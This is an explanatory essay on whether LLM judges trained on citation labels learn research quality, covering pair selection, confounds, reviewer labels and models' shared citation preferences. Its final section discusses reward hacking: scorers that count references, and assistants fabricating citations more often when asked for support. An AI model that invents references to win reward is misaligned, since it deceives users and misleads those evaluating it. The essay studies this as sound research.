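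On such pairs, the paper with more citations would also have the better reviews about nine times in ten. To reach 88.5%, the judge's preferences would need a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.45 with review scores, which would mean 60% to 65% accuracy on two random submissions. That is only slightly better than the 59% that Hoepner and colleagues reached on ordinary ICLR pairs with a model trained on review scores. By the same calculation, their model would score between 77% and 86% on Tong and colleagues' pairs.

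Huang and Zhou give a direct example of this effect. They had GPT-4o-mini rate ICLR 2025 papers from their abstracts. The ratings correlated with review scores at 0.42 in a sample spread evenly over the scoring scale, but at 0.20 across all 11,513 submissions.

Removing papers with divided reviews probably also helped the judge because it took out many of the papers on which citations and average reviews are most likely to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that highly cited ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 tended to have more divided scores. Memorization may have helped too, because many of these papers were public before the judge's underlying model was trained, and some were already well known by then.

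### What citations, reviews and attention have in common

The choice of pairs explains the high score but not the improvement from 76.8% to 88.5%. Part of the improvement may come from greater consistency between the two orders. The rest suggests that citations and reviews both reflect something a model can detect in an abstract.

Merit may partly explain why accepted papers get more citations, since a strong result should please reviewers and attract citations. But acceptance itself also raises citations, so a model that learns which papers collect citations also learns, in part, which papers reviewers accept.

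The judge was right on 86.3% of 599 pairs labelled by online attention, which makes merit a less complete explanation. If it had mainly learned to recognise careful work, it would probably do worse at predicting what people post about. An important-sounding topic, a large claim and clear writing would each help a paper on all three measures. These traits also tend to accompany good research, so the test can't separate them from merit. The online-attention pairs were also wide-gap pairs, drawn from papers that the researchers had originally paired as one heavily cited and one lightly cited, so attention and citations probably agree more often among them than in general.

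To rule out some simpler explanations, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of similar papers. In one test, both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and category. In another, the two abstracts were on related topics, according to a language model's measure of similarity. Citation training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge has learned more than which professors and broad topics are popular. It could still favour whichever of two similar papers makes the bigger claim.

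Citations and review scores also depend on some different things. In the models that Hoepner and colleagues trained, phrases such as "efficient exploration" and "adversarial objectives" moved predicted citations and predicted review scores in opposite directions.

### What matching by field and date leaves in

Matching removes most of the effect of a paper's age and field, but not the effect of how fashionable its topic is. A category such as machine learning contains both crowded and neglected topics, so a mediocre paper on a crowded topic can be labelled better than a good paper on a neglected one.

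Prestige can also influence the judge, even though it is not given the authors' names. Famous groups attract extra citations, which affect the labels. If these groups write in a recognisable style, or report experiments that few others can afford, the judge can learn to prefer those features.

Citations also fail to reward some kinds of rigour. A careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work may attract few citations, and would then be labelled the worse paper in its pair. In psychology, citation counts are a poor guide to whether a finding replicates. An abstract seldom reveals a weak experiment, so a judge that reads only abstracts could hardly learn to penalise weak experiments, even from perfect labels.

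### Training a judge for other fields

How well citation labels track quality depends on the field. Suppose two papers have citation scores two standard deviations apart, which is a wide gap. If citations and quality are jointly normal, the correlations from the UK's 2021 research assessment imply that the more cited paper has the higher grade 84% of the time in chemistry, 70% in mathematics and 51% in the field with the weakest correlation. Even allowing for noise in the grades, citation labels in that last field would be close to random as a guide to quality.

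A judge trained in such a field might still predict citations well, because topic and style can predict citations even where quality does not. High accuracy on held-out pairs would then not show that the judge had learned to recognize quality. There is already a mild case of this in the sciences. Tong and colleagues' judge was most accurate in mathematics, at 89.7%, compared with 81.2% in physics, although British reviewers' grades agree with citations much better in physics.

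Training the judge in one field and using it in another doesn't solve the problem. A version trained only on computer science pairs improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, so some of what predicts citations carries over. But in most of the humanities, even a correct prediction of citations is weak evidence of quality. For the social sciences, publication decisions are another possible source of labels. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that trained models on such decisions.

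### Learning from reviewers and from individual researchers

Review scores have the advantage of coming from someone who has read the paper and looked for faults, but they are scarce and noisy. Huang and Zhou estimate a reliability of 0.33 for a single ICLR 2025 reviewer and 0.66 for the average of about four. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers would pick the higher-scoring of two random submissions only about 80% of the time.

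Standards also differ between conferences. When Hoepner and colleagues combined reviews from all the venues in their data, their model did no better than chance at predicting which paper had better reviews. Citation counts were easier to predict in every set of papers they tried. Citations are also much easier to collect in bulk, which is a practical reason to train on them.

A judge trained on reviews would probably have somewhat different preferences from one trained on citations. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that reviewers' scores at ICLR did not predict which papers later changed the direction of research. The paper suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. It could trace influence only through citations between ICLR papers, so it would have missed a paper that mainly changed another field.

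Averages of either kind hide differences between researchers. Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. Each made 15 choices for a model to learn from and 10 for testing it. Two researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking can match both.

The method starts with a general judge and adjusts it to each person. The final score was 0.644 when it started with the citation-trained judge, 0.583 with a general-purpose judge, and 0.693 with a judge that Fan and colleagues built themselves. A score of 1 means that every choice was predicted correctly in both orders, and confident choices carry more weight. The test had only 70 choices, so the difference between 0.644 and 0.693 amounts to three or four of them.

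The adjustment made very little difference. Fan and colleagues' own judge scored 0.680 before it had seen any of a researcher's choices and 0.693 afterwards, a difference of about one choice in 70. Fifteen comparisons are probably too few to learn a person's taste reliably. Still, the disagreements show that experts do not all have the same taste, which is a reason to doubt that a judge trained on citations has learned scientific taste in general.

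### Models that choose references

Citation labels could also change because language models now help write papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested which papers these models cite when nothing reveals a paper's reputation. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to copy a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short articles, each citing at most 10 of 30 randomly drawn papers.

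The eleven models largely favoured the same papers. Their preferences correlated with one another at 0.65 on average, and models from different companies agreed nearly as well as models from the same company. The 12 most cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 16% expected by chance. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times. The models tended to prefer papers on core methods and theory to applied work. Rewording the abstracts made almost no difference, so the models were responding to content.

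Eight experts completed 53 of the same selections, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. One expert made 41 of the 53, so this probably isn't because experts' differing tastes cancelled out. That expert evidently had no strong fixed preference among the papers, or didn't choose very carefully. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the models agree with one another than that experts have better judgment.

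If authors accept the models' suggestions, this shared preference will affect citation counts. Suppose two equally good papers are each relevant to 1,000 new articles, and human authors cite each of them a third of the time. Models cite the first 60% of the time and the second 10%, a smaller difference than that between the most and least favoured papers in the experiment. If models choose the references for 300 of the articles, the first paper ends up with about 413 citations and the second with 263. The gap is 36% of the higher count, enough to pass Tong and colleagues' threshold, so the pair becomes a training example in which the first paper is labelled better.

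Matching papers by field and date can't remove this bias, because it favors some papers over others in the same field and year. More data won't remove it either. Using several companies' models would help only a little, since even the best mixture Alemohammad and colleagues found kept more than half of the excess concentration. A developer could count only citations from articles written before such models were common, but would then have no labels for recent research.

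The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. It covered one topic, and authors can reject a model's suggestions. It also showed papers at random, whereas search engines may show well-cited papers more often, which could strengthen the effect. Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the exercise over 12 rounds, adding the models' own articles to the pool each time. The eight models in this part cited a real paper 33% of the times it appeared at first and 63% by the end, but real papers' share of all citations fell to 16% as model-written ones came to dominate the pool. The models agreed much less about which model-written papers to cite.

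### Judges that reward more references

Preference labels could change in a similar way if whoever assigns them prefers text with more references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a simple scoring model to see what such a preference would reward. The model's only inputs are the number of citations in an answer, their format, and whether the author names and publication venues look plausible. It does not check whether the cited works exist.

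Naboulsi's scorer compared answers from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with answers from the finished assistant built on it, and preferred the assistant's answer 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The scorer was rewarding the number of citations, and how plausible they looked added almost nothing. It is much simpler than the reward models that developers use, so the result shows what a carelessly designed scorer would reward but doesn't show how those models behave.

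Rewarding the number of citations is risky because models can invent references. When Naboulsi asked assistants to support their answers with citations, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. A judge that counts references without checking them would label many of those answers "better", and a reward model trained on those labels would reinforce fabrication in the next model. Naboulsi didn't train any models with such rewards and considers this explanation of fabricated citations possible but unproven.

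Real references added for the same reason would raise the citation counts from which later judges learn. Longer reference lists might also weaken the models' shared preference for certain papers. When Alemohammad and colleagues ran trials without a limit of 10 references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers they saw, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. Citations would be spread more evenly, but each would give less information about the cited paper.
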